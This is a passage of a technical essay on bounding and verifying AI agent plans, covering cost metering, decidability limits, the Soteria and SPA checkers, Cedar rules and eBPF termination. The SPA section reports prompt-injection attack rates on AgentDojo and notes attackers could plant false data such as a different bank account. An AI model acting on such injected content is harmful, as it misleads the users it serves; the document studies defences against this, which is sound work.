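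For some kinds of rule, the server calculates how much computation the rule could need in the worst case when an administrator submits it, and rejects the rule if the amount is too high. Google's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023) explains that this estimate uses any maximum lengths the administrator has declared for lists and strings. A rule that compares every pair of items in a list needs at most about 10,000 comparisons if the list is limited to 100 items. Without a declared maximum, the server has to allow for a very long list and may reject the same rule.

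Kubernetes also counts the actual cost as a rule runs and stops the rule at a limit. pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2024) lists limits of 1,000,000 units for one expression, or about a tenth of a second, and 10,000,000 units for a whole set of rules. Google says reaching the limit is rare but possible, for example when a rule goes through a single very large list.

Both safeguards depend on assigning the right number of units to each outside function. Kubernetes developers had assigned about 350,000 units to a function that checks a user's permissions, so that an expression could make two checks but not three. cici37 (2024) reported in *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy* that, for one type of rule, the software had never loaded these values and counted each check as the default 1 unit. The counter worked, but it allowed a practically unlimited number of checks. The feature was already in general use, so the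 developers also had to consider existing rules that would exceed the limit once the values were corrected.

Overestimates block harmless rules. Red Hat recorded a bug in which the estimator ignored the declared maximum length of certain fields and so greatly overestimated the cost of rules that used them.

### Metering the run

Ethereum meters contracts by charging for each step in a unit called gas. This works even for contracts with arbitrary loops, because the sender of a transaction limits the total gas it can use. When one contract calls another, it passes on part of its remaining gas, and the called contract can use no more than that.

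Since 2016, Ethereum has let a contract pass at most 63/64 of its remaining gas to a contract it calls. Ignoring the gas used by the call itself, a contract with 1,000,000 units left can pass on 984,375 and keeps 15,625. If the called contract uses up its share, Ethereum undoes that contract's changes, and the caller can respond to the failure with the gas it kept. The rule also limits nesting, since less than half the original gas is left after 45 nested calls.

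An agent system can divide a budget among subagents in the same way. The 780 calls in the earlier example could then never cost more than the first agent's budget. Unlike an advance estimate, this works for any program, but a meter guarantees only that spending stops at the limit. A correct estimate below the budget also guarantees that the plan won't run out of money.

A meter for agents has to act before each call, because a model provider charges for a call even if it exceeds the budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a library that reserves an estimated maximum before each call, refuses the call if too little money remains, and returns the unused part afterward. The simplest method of estimating was cautious and tied up four to six times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly in advance reduced the reserved amount to about the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per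 call.

The reservation may still be too small for models that reason at length before they answer. Khan found that providers charge for the hidden reasoning tokens and that the usual output limit does not cover them. The provider's own controls on reasoning therefore have to be the main limit.

Parallel subagents can overspend a shared budget if each one checks the balance before any of them has recorded its spending. In Khan's test of this mistake, all 30 runs exceeded the limit, but none of 30 did when a lock covered both the check and the spending. Khan's library uses an affine type for budgets, so a program that gives the same budget to two subagents does not compile.

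### What a stopped plan leaves behind

A CEL rule only reads data and returns a result, so stopping it midway wastes some computation but changes nothing. In the discussion of the pricing bug, one developer noted that an expression with 29 permission checks could complete 28 before the last one exhausted the budget.

When an Ethereum transaction runs out of gas, the network undoes its changes to the contracts' data, but the sender still pays for the gas.

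An agent's plan usually has neither protection. Consider these lines:

```
r = call("charge", customer, amount)
s = call("record_payment", customer, r)
return "done"
```

Suppose a call to `charge` costs at most 3 cents and a call to `record_payment` at most 1 cent. If 3 cents remain in the budget, a meter that checks only the next call lets the plan charge the customer, then stops it before it records the payment. The customer may be charged again later. Raising the budget afterward helps only if someone notices what happened and can resume the plan from the right line.

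For a loop-free plan, the interpreter can prevent this by combining the estimate with the meter. Before each call that changes something, it calculates the maximum cost of the rest of the plan and continues only if the budget covers it. In the example, it would charge the customer only if at least 4 cents remained in the budget. The calculation is the same as at the start of the plan, but it uses the actual lengths of the earlier answers, so the new bound is often lower.

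This protects the plan from running out of money only if the tools stay within their stated maximums. It doesn't help if `record_payment` fails for another reason, such as a server error, so the plan still needs a branch that retries the recording or refunds the charge. The budget has to cover that branch too.

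## What can still be checked by reading the plan?

A reviewer who reads a plan can rule out some calls without knowing anything about the tools, but often cannot tell whether a call will happen. This plan runs a program M, whose text it contains as a constant, and then sends an email:

```
r = call("run", M, "")
s = call("send_email", manager, r)
return "done"
```

The plan cannot send the email before M has finished, because the interpreter reaches the second line only when `run` returns. Every run that finishes has also called `send_email` exactly once. Both facts are clear from the text. But the plan sends the email only if M halts, so no program can determine for every M whether that will happen. (We assume that programs inside `run` cannot send email themselves.)

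A time limit does not remove the problem. Suppose `halts_within` runs M for n steps and returns "yes" if M has halted by then:

```
a = call("halts_within", M, n)
if a == "yes":
    s = call("send_email", manager, n)
    return "sent"
else:
    return "not sent"
```

This tool is total, so every run of the plan finishes. But the plan sends an email on some input n exactly when M halts, so no program can decide in general whether such a plan can send an email.

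### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that almost every question about what programs compute is undecidable. His theorem covers any property that some partial computable functions have and others lack, such as "returns an answer on every input" or "returns 'refund' on some input". No program can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether the function it computes has such a property.

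The theorem also applies to loop-free plans that can call `run`. Take a property that the function with no values at all lacks, and let q be a program whose function has it. For any program M, we can write this plan with input x:

```
r = call("run", M, "")
y = call("run", q, x)
return y
```

If M halts, the plan computes the same function as q and has the property. If M never halts, the plan never returns anything and lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If a plan that never returns anything has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

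Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a plan's text itself, such as which tools it names. The theorem also applies only if plans can call a tool as powerful as `run`. If a plan's only tool is `succ`, a reviewer can work out with simple arithmetic when each path occurs and what it returns.

A checker can still be useful for plans with powerful tools if it covers every answer the tools might give. If no path in the call tree sends an email before an approval, no run does either. If some path does, the checker may reject a harmless plan, because the actual tools may never give the answers that lead to that path.

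### What the text shows about calls

For the billing plan from the beginning, a reviewer can answer four questions without knowing how the tools work:

| Question | Answer | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools can the plan call? | `find_invoice`, `check_payment` and `send_reminder` | A tool name computed during the run, or a tool that runs code |
| When can it send a reminder? | Only after `check_payment` returns "overdue" | The same |
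| How many calls can it make? | At most three | A tool that runs code |
| Which tools can receive the answer from `find_invoice`? | `check_payment` and `send_reminder` | Any of these, or tools that share stored data |

If tool names did not have to be constants, a plan could choose a tool during the run:

```
t = call("choose_tool", request)
r = call(t, customer)
return r
```

The text still shows that the plan makes at most two calls, but the second could go to any installed tool, including one that deletes the customer's account. A designer can let the plan choose between tools and keep the possible choices visible in the text by requiring a separate condition for each tool, such as `if t == "refund"` followed by a call to `refund`.

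Code in a string has a similar effect, because it can use everything that the tool running it can reach.

Data can also move between tools without passing through the plan's variables:

```
a = call("get_salary", employee)
b = call("set", "note", a)
c = call("get", "note")
d = call("send_email", customer, c)
return "done"
```

No variable connects `a` to `c`, but the email contains the salary because `set` and `get` use the same store. The reviewer has to assume that an answer from `get` may contain anything `set` has received.

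Conditions can reveal information too. The billing plan does not pass `status` to `send_reminder`, but anyone who sees the reminder can infer that the status was "overdue".

### Listing calls in advance

The billing plan names its tools, but a reviewer cannot list every call with all its arguments, because the invoice number is unknown until `find_invoice` returns. A complete list is possible only if no call depends on the result of an earlier one.

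*Free Applicative Functors* (Capriotti and Kaposi, 2014) studies this restriction in Haskell. In an *applicative* program, the programmer fixes all the calls in advance, and a function without side effects combines the answers at the end. Another program can therefore count the calls before the run, merge duplicate queries or send requests to different servers in parallel. In a *monadic* program, each answer goes to a function that produces the rest of the program, and a checker cannot see that rest without running the function.

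One of their monadic examples fetches a list of blog posts and then updates the email address in each. The number of updates equals the number of posts, so no analysis of the program alone can determine it. Applicative programs avoid this uncertainty but cannot even copy data from one server to another, because the content of the second request depends on the answer to the first.

Mokhov, Lukyanov and colleagues (2019) introduced an intermediate form, *selective* composition, in which the programmer declares every call in advance and the answers determine which calls happen. An analysis can overestimate or underestimate the effects of such a program, according to the documentation for their library, Hackage's *Selective applicative functors*. For the billing plan, the overestimate would contain all three tools, and the underestimate only `find_invoice` and `check_payment`, which every finished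 run calls.

*Freer Arrows and Why You Need Them in Haskell* (2025) describes another intermediate form, in which one call's answer can become the next call's argument. An analysis can still list the effects in advance, but not the data that will pass between them.

| Form of program | How an answer can affect later calls | What we can list before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Applicative | Not at all | Every call and its arguments |
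| Selective | It can determine whether a call happens | Every call that might happen |
| Arrow | It can supply arguments | Every call, without those arguments |
| Loop-free plan | It can do both | Every call that might happen, without those arguments |
| Monadic | It can determine the whole rest of the program | The first call |

A call tree has the monadic form, since each answer leads to its own subtree. A plan's text is easier to analyze than an arbitrary tree because it describes all the branches in a few lines.

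### Tools as uninterpreted functions

A reviewer may want to know whether a rewritten plan always returns the same result as the original. For loop-free plans, we can answer this by treating tools as uninterpreted functions, which means assuming only that a tool gives equal answers to equal inputs. *Decidable Verification of Uninterpreted Programs* (Mathur, Madhusudan and Viswanathan, 2018) analyzes a language with copying, function calls, equality tests and `while` loops. Without the loops, that language is almost the same as the small plan language. *What's Decidable About Program Verification Modulo Axioms?* (2019) notes that a program that passes verification under this assumption is correct whatever its functions do.

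We call two plans equivalent if they return the same string for every input and every choice of total, stateless tools. A method called congruence closure can decide this:

1. Choose a path through each plan. List the equalities that must hold if both runs take these paths, from the assignments and the successful tests. List the inequalities from the failed tests, and add that different constants are unequal.
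2. Put all expressions that the list makes equal in the same group. If two calls to one tool have arguments in the same groups, merge the groups that contain their answers. Repeat this until nothing changes.
3. If a group contains two expressions that must be unequal, the two paths cannot occur together. Otherwise, the two returned values must be in the same group.
4. Repeat for every pair of paths.

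The method always finishes, because loop-free plans have finitely many paths and expressions. If the returned values are in different groups in step 3, the plans are not equivalent, because we can define tools that make them return different strings. To do this, we give each group its own string (or its constant, if it contains one) and define the tools by a finite table that matches the groups.

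Congruence closure can find equalities that are hard to see. Suppose `deputy` returns the person who stands in for an employee x. A plan has confirmed that three successive calls starting from x lead back to x, and so do five. The third call returns x, so the fourth and fifth calls repeat the first and second. The fifth call returns x, so the second does too. The third call therefore has the same input as the first, so the first also returns x, which makes x their own deputy.

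The assumption that equal inputs give equal answers fails for stateful tools. Consider this plan:

```
a = call("balance", account)
r = call("pay", bill, account)
b = call("balance", account)
return b
```

Congruence closure puts `a` and `b` in the same group because they come from the same tool with the same argument, so it wrongly treats the plan as equivalent to one that calls `balance` once and returns the answer. If the account contains 100 and the bill is 30, the original plan pays the bill and returns 70, while the shorter one returns 100 and leaves the bill unpaid.

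The remedy is to have the plan carry the bank's state along, as in the earlier deposit example:

```
s1, a = call("balance", s0, account)
s2, r = call("pay", s1, bill, account)
s3, b = call("balance", s2, account)
return s3, b
```

The two calls to `balance` now have different first arguments, `s0` and `s2`, so congruence closure no longer merges their answers. Because the plan also returns `s3`, an equivalent plan must leave the bank in the same state, and an optimizer cannot simply remove the payment.

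If `balance` has a contract never to change the state, we can add the equalities s1 = s0 and s3 = s2. Then two balance checks with no payment between them once again give the same answer, so the second is unnecessary. If other people can change the account during the run, each call needs a new, unknown state as its input.

Treating tools as uninterpreted functions also leaves out what we know about particular tools. Congruence closure cannot show that `add(x, y)` equals `add(y, x)`, because this is true of addition but not of every tool. To use such a fact, we have to state it as an axiom.

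### Equivalence with loops

A plan with `while` loops can have infinitely many paths, so we can no longer check them pair by pair. *On formalised computer programs* (Luckham, Park and Paterson, 1970) proved that equivalence is undecidable for program schemas, which are programs whose functions and tests are uninterpreted. Paterson's proof reduces the halting problem to schema equivalence, according to *Equivalence of Linear, Free, Liberal, Structured Program Schemas is Decidable* (Laurence, Danicic and colleagues, 2006).

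Mathur and colleagues prove a similar result for verification. No program can decide whether an arbitrary uninterpreted program always ends with values that satisfy a given condition. Their proof represents the number i as a function f applied i times to a starting value, and uses a second function g to undo f. The program ignores any case where f and g do not behave this way, so it can keep two counters and imitate a counter machine.

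Mathur and colleagues also define a class of programs with loops, called coherent programs, for which verification is decidable. A coherent program meets two conditions:

- If it computes a value that it has computed before, one of its variables still holds that value.
- If it finds that two variables are equal, it still has every value that it computed from either of them.

For example, this program finds the message two places before `last` in a thread of at least three messages:

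```
b = call("next", a)
c = call("next", b)
while c != last:
    a = call("next", a)
    b = c
    c = call("next", c)
return a
```

The call `next(a)` inside the loop repeats an earlier call, but `b` still holds the answer, so the program is coherent. A version that did not keep the middle message would return the same result but would not be coherent.

A checker can verify a coherent program by tracking which of its current variables are equal, which are unequal, and which hold the result of calling a tool on others. With a fixed number of variables and tools, there are finitely many such descriptions, so the checker can follow a loop until no new ones appear. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the checker needs only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. An algorithm can also determine whether adding a given number of variables would make a program coherent.

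Govind V K, Shoham and Gurfinkel (2021), in *Logical Characterization of Coherent Uninterpreted Programs*, found an error in the original proof, which works only for functions with one argument. In their counterexample, x and y start with the same value. The program then replaces x with f(a, x) and y with f(b, y), so no variable holds the old value. If it later turns out that a equals b, then x must equal y, but the original method has lost the information needed to infer this. Their new proof also keeps conditional facts such as "if a equals b, then x equals y", and it confirms that verification of coherent programs is decidable.

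### Contracts and Soteria

Contracts let a checker use specific facts about tools. For example, the contract for a payment tool may require a positive amount (a precondition) and guarantee a confirmation number (a postcondition). *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses such contracts to prove plans correct before an agent acts.

In Soteria, a language model writes a plan as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. The system rejects plans with cycles. It translates the rest into Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier, and tries to prove three things:

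- Every tool call meets the tool's precondition.
- Every step is reachable, and the plan always has a next step until it reaches an end.
- Every path to an end follows the organization's policies.

The proof keeps a description of what must be true at each step. It adds the tool's postcondition after each call and the relevant condition at each branch. To check policies about several calls, it also keeps a log that exists only in the proof.

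In one example, an airline's policy requires each cancellation in the log to follow a check confirming that the passenger has not flown any part of that reservation. A model writes a plan that looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked it within 24 hours and cancels it. The log would contain a cancellation but no check for completed flights, so Dafny reports an error before the agent calls any tool. The model can then repair the plan and resubmit it, up to a fixed number of times.

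He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline, 114 from a shop and 43 involving files, documents and a terminal. By default, another model carries out the plan and may depart from it, so Soteria also checks each call against the contracts and policies during the run. It blocked every violation. The best result for any other safeguard was 93% of tasks free of violations. Soteria's perfect score is unsurprising, because it blocks calls using the same rules the test uses to count violations.

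The share of tasks completed without a violation is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria achieved 88% on the airline tasks and 90% on the shop tasks, compared with 56% and 47% for the best alternative. On the file tasks, Soteria completed 19%. The same model without safeguards completed 30% but broke a rule in more than half of those cases, so it completed only 12% without a violation.

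Adding the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks shows how much each contributed. "Success" means that the agent completed the task without a violation:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
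| With reusable sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With checks during the run as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone made little difference because the model did not have to follow the verified plan. A proof about the plan does not apply to what the agent does unless the system strictly enforces the plan. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan.

Reading the plan helps with some rules that are difficult to enforce one call at a time. One policy requires the agent to read a file after writing it. A check during the write can't enforce this policy, because the agent has not yet broken it. The verifier can confirm before the plan runs that every completed path includes a read after the write.

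Soteria's proofs assume that the contracts describe the tools correctly. If a tool's answer violates a postcondition, the system stops the run, but it cannot detect every false contract. For example, a tool might report a successful cancellation without changing the airline's database. People also have to check the policies, which a model translates into logic. This took a few hours for each group of tasks, and He and colleagues still had to correct some policies when they audited the results.

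Soteria does not prove that a plan will terminate. Its progress check shows that the plan has no dead ends, but does not rule out a tool call that never returns. In strict mode, the agent can also retry a failed call at the same step, so the lack of cycles does not limit the number of attempts. The verifier may also fail to complete a proof, because policies can include arithmetic and statements about all calls in a log. Soteria then uses the plan that passed the most checks and relies on runtime checks.

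### Information flow in SPA

*SPA* checks where data goes, not whether each action is correct. A model writes the complete plan before any tool runs, and an interpreter follows it exactly. The person who deploys the system labels each tool by how secret and how trustworthy its outputs are. The labels also specify how secret the tool's inputs may be and how trustworthy they must be.

The checker reads the plan from top to bottom and assigns a label to each variable. A value computed from several others is as secret as the most secret of them and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. If another model summarizes an untrusted email, the summary is also untrusted. Every call inside a condition or loop also inherits the labels of the data that controls that condition or loop.

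Suppose `find_invoice` reads invoices that arrive by email, so its results are untrusted, and `send_reminder` accepts only trusted inputs. The checker rejects the billing plan for passing the invoice number to `send_reminder`. Removing that argument would not help, because the condition would still depend on `status`, which came from an untrusted invoice. An attacker could therefore influence whether the customer receives a reminder.

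This strictness makes many useful tasks impossible. On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, SPA completed 53.0% of the 97 ordinary tasks without information-flow checks and 29.0% with them. The checks rejected about 53% of plans. They reduced the number of successful attacks from four in 949 attempts (0.4%) to none. All four were on banking tasks.

The security benefit was small in this test because writing the plan in advance had already prevented almost all the attacks. The checks could matter more if attackers supplied false data, such as a different bank account number, instead of instructions. The result was similar in *SPA*'s extension of AgentDojo to several successive requests, where completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3% and successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2%. The study used one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and its attacks were not designed to exploit data stored between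 requests. Checking individual fields or arguments could let more legitimate plans through.

Unlike Soteria, SPA allows for tools that return wrong answers, even tools that an attacker controls. But it assumes that the labels are right, so if someone wrongly marks an email reader as trustworthy, the checker will allow the contents of emails to determine a payment. In Zhou and colleagues' system, types can enforce similar rules on code that an agent writes during a run.

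SPA does not come with a proof of termination either. The earlier argument about `for` loops applies to its plans if every tool returns. Tools in isolated containers have a time limit, but SPA can also run tools inside the agent's own process. If a tool fails, SPA ends the whole request, so a plan could stop after making a payment but before recording it.

### Decisions without outside calls

Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services released as open source in 2023, avoids uncertainty about tools by not allowing rules to call them. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action:

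```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"sendReminder",
    resource
)
when { context.status == "overdue" };
```

The application has to look up the payment status first and pass it to Cedar as part of `context`. Cedar then evaluates the rule without contacting any other service. Cedar has no loops or user-defined recursive functions, so every evaluation finishes.

Cedar's designers also limited its operations so that a program can translate rules into logical formulas without losing information. An analysis can then determine whether two sets of rules permit exactly the same requests, for instance after an administrator reorganizes them. Rice's theorem rules out a general check of this kind for plans that call a universal tool.

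But the analysis covers only the decision. It cannot show that the application looked up the right invoice or that the customer has not paid since. A rule also cannot fetch more data partway through, so the application must fetch everything in advance. A plan can check whether the invoice is overdue and look up the customer's payment history only if it is, but then part of the plan's behavior depends on a tool that the reviewer may not be able to check.

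## How have these guarantees held up in deployed systems?

Since 2014, Linux has included eBPF, a restricted language whose programs can call much more powerful functions. Administrators use it to add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An eBPF program runs whenever a particular event occurs, such as a network packet arriving. It might drop the packet or record how long the kernel took to process it. An error in kernel code can crash or freeze the whole machine, so Linux checks every eBPF program before loading it.

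### What the verifier checks

Developers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust, and a compiler translates them into simple instructions. A part of the kernel called the verifier then follows the possible paths through these instructions and tracks what kind of value each variable holds. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what the verifier tries to establish:

- The program accesses only memory that it may use, and treats the data there as the right type.
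- It releases every lock or other kernel resource that it acquires, whichever path it takes, and never holds two locks at once.
- It finishes.
- It stays within the kernel's small, fixed-size stack.

If the verifier cannot establish all of these, the kernel refuses to load the program, even if the program is harmless.

eBPF originally guaranteed termination the way a loop-free plan does, by banning loops and strictly limiting the number of instructions (Alden, *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*, 2025). Developers wanted longer programs, and the verifier now accepts some loops. It still evaluates a simple `for` loop one iteration at a time until it reaches the exit (LWN, *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, 2026). Because the verifier examines only a limited number of instructions, it may reject a long loop that would have finished.

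An eBPF program cannot freely access the kernel's data, and the verifier cannot analyze complicated calculations. The program calls helpers, which are ordinary kernel functions, for such work. According to *bpf-helpers(7)* in the Linux man-pages, programs may call only helpers on an approved list.

Helpers play the role of tools. The verifier checks argument types before each call, but not the code inside the helper. Like the termination theorem for loop-free plans, its conclusions assume that every call returns.

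### How much code the verifier leaves out

Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* that helpers had undermined eBPF's guarantees. They counted the other kernel functions that each of the 249 helpers in Linux 5.18 can reach. A helper that returns the number of the current process reaches none, but 52.2% of helpers reach at least 30 and 34.5% reach at least 500. The largest helper's call graph contains 4,845 functions. The true numbers may be higher, because the analysis did not follow calls through function pointers, whose targets are chosen at run time.

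A large call graph may contain no faults, so Jia and colleagues searched the kernel's change history for security-related fixes to eBPF in 2021 and 2022 and confirmed each one by hand. They found 40 bugs, 18 in helpers and 22 in the verifier. Six of the seven null-pointer bugs were in helpers, while all five leaks of kernel memory addresses came from the verifier.

These numbers show that a program can pass verification and still do damage, either through a helper or because the verifier made a mistake. They don't measure how much verification helps, because when the verifier stops a faulty program from loading, no bug fix records it. The totals also count minor and serious bugs equally.

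Jia and colleagues also wrote two programs that passed verification and then broke its guarantees. One crashed the kernel through a bug in a helper, which they reported to the kernel's developers. The other ran for far too long without exploiting any bug.

### A loop that ends after 18,700 years

The second program used `bpf_loop`, a helper that Linux 5.17 introduced for long loops. It is a callback tool much like `iterate`, except that the function it repeats can end the loop early. eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_loop* gives the maximum as 2^23 (8,388,608) rounds. Because of this cap, every call to `bpf_loop` ends as long as each run of the function ends, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the rounds one by one.

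The function can itself call `bpf_loop`, however, and each level of nesting multiplies the number of rounds by up to 2^23. The table shows how long the loops take if every call uses the maximum and we count only the time spent in the innermost function:

| Nested loops | Innermost rounds | At 1 nanosecond per round | At 100 nanoseconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^23, about 8.4 million | 8.4 milliseconds | 0.84 seconds |
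| 2 | 2^46, about 70 trillion | 19.5 hours | 81 days |
| 3 | 2^69, about 590 billion billion | 18,700 years | 1.9 million years |

One nanosecond is a realistic time for a round that does nothing. When Dwivedi (2025), a kernel developer, timed empty loops of other kinds on an Intel server, each round took between 0.36 and 1.19 nanoseconds.

Jia and colleagues' program ran for 800 seconds while holding a lock that other parts of the kernel had to wait for, which caused the kernel to report stalls. They could choose how long it ran, and they calculated that a version with more nesting would run for millions of years.

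The program would eventually finish, so this result supports matklad's objection to relying on termination alone. The problem was also visible in the program's text, since a reviewer can multiply the caps of nested loops and see that two levels may take most of a day. A verifier could reject programs when this product is too high. But it would then also reject programs that allow millions of rounds and normally stop after a few, much as Kubernetes rejects rules whose lists have no declared maximum length.

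Counting rounds also isn't enough to predict how long a program will run. Sahu (2024), in *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF*, points out that programs can run extraordinarily long because of contention, which is competition with other software for the same resource. The same instructions take much longer on a busy machine.

### In defense of helpers

Kernel developers have good reasons to trust helpers more than arbitrary code. Helpers are part of the kernel, so developers review them before adding them. *Rex* counts only about 200 helpers and notes that a typical one carries out a complete operation. An eBPF program therefore rarely has to make several low-level calls in the right order, and for most helpers it is enough to check what kind of value each argument is. Kernel modules, the older way to extend Linux, can call far more functions and undergo no comparable check.

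The designers of eBPF also had a limited aim. Normally, only trusted users with full administrative rights load these programs, and the verifier protects them from their own mistakes. The 800-second program was built deliberately, but a mistake could have a similar effect. If a developer nests two loops of a million rounds each, and each round of the inner loop takes one nanosecond, the program runs for about 17 minutes.

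A stricter language can also lead to more unchecked code. Jia and colleagues cite a study that identified 16 helpers which exist only because eBPF programs could not do the work themselves. These include `bpf_loop`, a helper that converts text to a number, and one that compares strings. In a more expressive language, these operations could be written and checked as part of the program.

The restrictions also take up developers' time. *Rex* identifies 72 changes in popular eBPF projects that developers made because the verifier rejected a safe program. The most common remedy was to split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a cache for web data, needed two programs in principle but had to write seven. These changes came from a search for such cases, so they don't show what share of safe programs the verifier rejects.

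### Stopping a program while it runs

The kernel can't simply kill an eBPF program when it exceeds a time limit. As Alden explains, the program may hold a lock, and other parts of the kernel would then wait for it forever. In February 2025, the developer Juntong Deng proposed that the kernel track everything a program has acquired, so that it could release those resources after stopping the program. A reader of Alden's article objected that this could leave data half changed. A program often takes a lock to make several changes that belong together. If the kernel stops it after the first change and releases the lock, other programs can read the inconsistent data. A meter that stops an agent's plan midway can also leave related changes unfinished.

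Linux already let developers stop some loops from within by adding an instruction called `may_goto`, which exits the loop once it reaches a limit. The limit was originally about 8 million iterations. In March 2025, Dwivedi proposed replacing it with a 250-millisecond time limit on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers.

The time limit was meant to let loops run longer, for example while they wait for a lock. An empty loop used up its 8 million rounds in 3 milliseconds, but could complete about 590 million under the new limit. For loops that do more work in each round, the time limit can be much stricter than the count. If a round takes a microsecond, 8 million rounds take more than 8 seconds. The stated reason for the Linux kernel's *s390/bpf* change, which brought the time limit to IBM mainframes, is that a count of rounds alone doesn't prevent a program from running for a very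 long time.

The time limit applies to a loop, not the whole program. The kernel tracks time separately for each active function call, and `bpf_loop` has its own cap. Dwivedi left limiting a program's total running time to a future mechanism for canceling programs.

Williams and Sahu (2023), in *When BPF programs need to die*, had already proposed such a mechanism. To stop a program, the kernel replaces every helper call, except those that release resources, with a call that does nothing. The program then runs quickly to its end, releasing its locks. This works because the verifier has checked that every path releases them, whatever the helpers return, so the guarantee holds even after the helpers stop returning real results.

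In September 2025, Sahu and Chintamaneni proposed a version of this idea that starts when the kernel detects a stalled processor and can stop long runs of `bpf_loop`. It needs at least one other processor to be free to do this.

### Rex

*Rex* drops the verifier instead of adding to it. Developers write programs in a safe subset of Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and a small runtime system handles what the compiler can't check. The programs can contain any loops, so Rex leaves out `bpf_loop`. It keeps the helpers that interact with the kernel and wraps each one in Rust code that makes sure the arguments are valid.

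A watchdog timer enforces termination. At regular intervals on each processor, it compares the program's starting time with the current time. If the program has run for too long, the timer redirects it to a routine that releases its resources, using a list that Rex kept during the run. Rex then removes the program from the kernel, along with its stored data and any other Rex programs that share this data, because the data may be inconsistent. This answers the objection to Deng's proposal, but it also stops programs that did nothing wrong.

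The watchdog timer doesn't interrupt helpers, since that could damage the kernel's own records. If time runs out during a call, Rex records this and stops the program when the helper returns. So Rex drops the restrictions on loops but keeps the termination theorem's central assumption that every helper returns. If one never returned, the watchdog would wait forever. Rex prevents one such case, in which a program waits for a lock it already holds, by allowing only one lock at a time, as eBPF does.

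Rex's runtime checks add little time. An empty program took 42.6 nanoseconds, compared with 42.1 in eBPF, and acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds instead of 130. The researchers' Rex version of BMC handled 1.98 million requests per second on eight processor cores, compared with 1.92 million for the original, and had 326 lines of code instead of 513. But Rex's safety depends on the Rust compiler being correct, and that compiler is much larger than the eBPF verifier. Like eBPF in practice, Rex also has no protection against a harmful program from someone with the right to load one.

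### The position in 2026

Linux still verifies eBPF programs before it loads them. The kernel developer Eduard Zingerman is improving how the verifier handles simple loops, so that it doesn't have to evaluate every iteration. In July, Jiang (2026) submitted *bpf, riscv*, a change that would extend the 250-millisecond limit on running programs to RISC-V processors.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a method in which the developer's computer, instead of the kernel, finds the proof that a program is safe. The kernel only checks the proof, which is easier than finding it. This could reduce errors in the verifier and let it accept more programs. It wouldn't help with a program that takes 18,700 years to run, because that program also has a correct proof of termination.

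### Where agents keep their stopping rules

Many agents have no written plan for a verifier to check. Instead, a developer writes a configuration file that typically specifies a model, its instructions and its tools. A framework, a library of ready-made agent code, reads the file and runs the loop in which the model chooses one tool after another. Whether the agent is certain to stop may therefore depend on code outside the file.

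Liu surveyed such files in the paper that introduced λ_A, collecting 2,225 files from GitHub through 43 searches and scans of 17 major repositories. Of these, 835 were valid agent configurations. Liu then used a checker based on λ_A to look for missing parts, including a tool the agent can use to declare its task finished.

The checker reported that 483 configurations had no such tool. In 88 of them, or 10.5% of all configurations checked, it found no other way to stop. Another 95 had a limit on the number of rounds. The remaining 300 used CrewAI, LangChain or AutoGen, frameworks that have stopping rules in their own code.

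A round limit is a stronger guarantee of termination than a framework's own rules. The limit always ends the loop if every call returns, whereas the framework's rules may depend on what the model writes. AutoGen, for instance, can end a conversation when a message matches a particular text, so without a separate limit the conversation continues for as long as no message matches. Liu's checker nevertheless rates the 95 configurations with a round limit as a more serious problem than the 300 that rely on a framework, because an agent that reaches its limit may stop before it has finished the task.

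Some of the 88 configurations may describe agents that are unable to run forever, because a project's Python code can set a limit that the configuration file leaves out. To find out how often this happens, Liu drew a random sample of 50 errors that the checker had reported outside CrewAI and read the rest of each project. In 27 cases the part reported missing was absent from the whole project, and in the other 23 the code or an environment setting supplied it. The checker's precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 54%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 67%.

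Liu then extended the checker to read each project's Python code. The extended version removed 22 of the 23 false alarms and kept all 27 correct reports, so precision rose to 27 out of 28, or 96%. In a larger sample of 175 reports, precision rose from 51% to 100%. These figures are good evidence that an agent's stopping rules and other settings are often split between two places, and that a program can find many of them by reading both.

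The samples provide less evidence about agents that fail to stop. Of the 50 reports, 28 concerned missing instructions, 14 missing round limits and 8 missing models. None concerned a missing tool for finishing, so the reports don't directly test the figure of 88. The survey's main results list only one round-limit error, so it is unclear how a random sample of errors could include 14.

Precision also doesn't measure how many problems a checker misses. Liu tested this separately by introducing 42 faults into ten working configurations. The checker found them all, but every fault was of a kind that its rules describe. In the larger sample, the extended checker also dismissed one correct report.

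The 51% for that sample depends on its mix of frameworks. Without the Python code, only 5% of the reports about CrewAI were correct, because CrewAI projects define their tools in Python. CrewAI accounted for 75 of the 175 reports in the sample but 441 of the 835 configurations in the survey. If its share of the sample had matched its share of the survey, the checker's precision without the Python code would probably have been lower.

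Public files on GitHub may also differ from the agents that companies use. They include examples and abandoned experiments, and Liu's searches did not sample even the public files at random. The survey examined files rather than runs, so it can't show how often an agent failed to stop. Liu's 10.5% is far higher than the under 1% that Hou and colleagues found, but Liu counted configurations in which the checker found no stopping rule, while Hou and colleagues counted only loops they had confirmed in source code.

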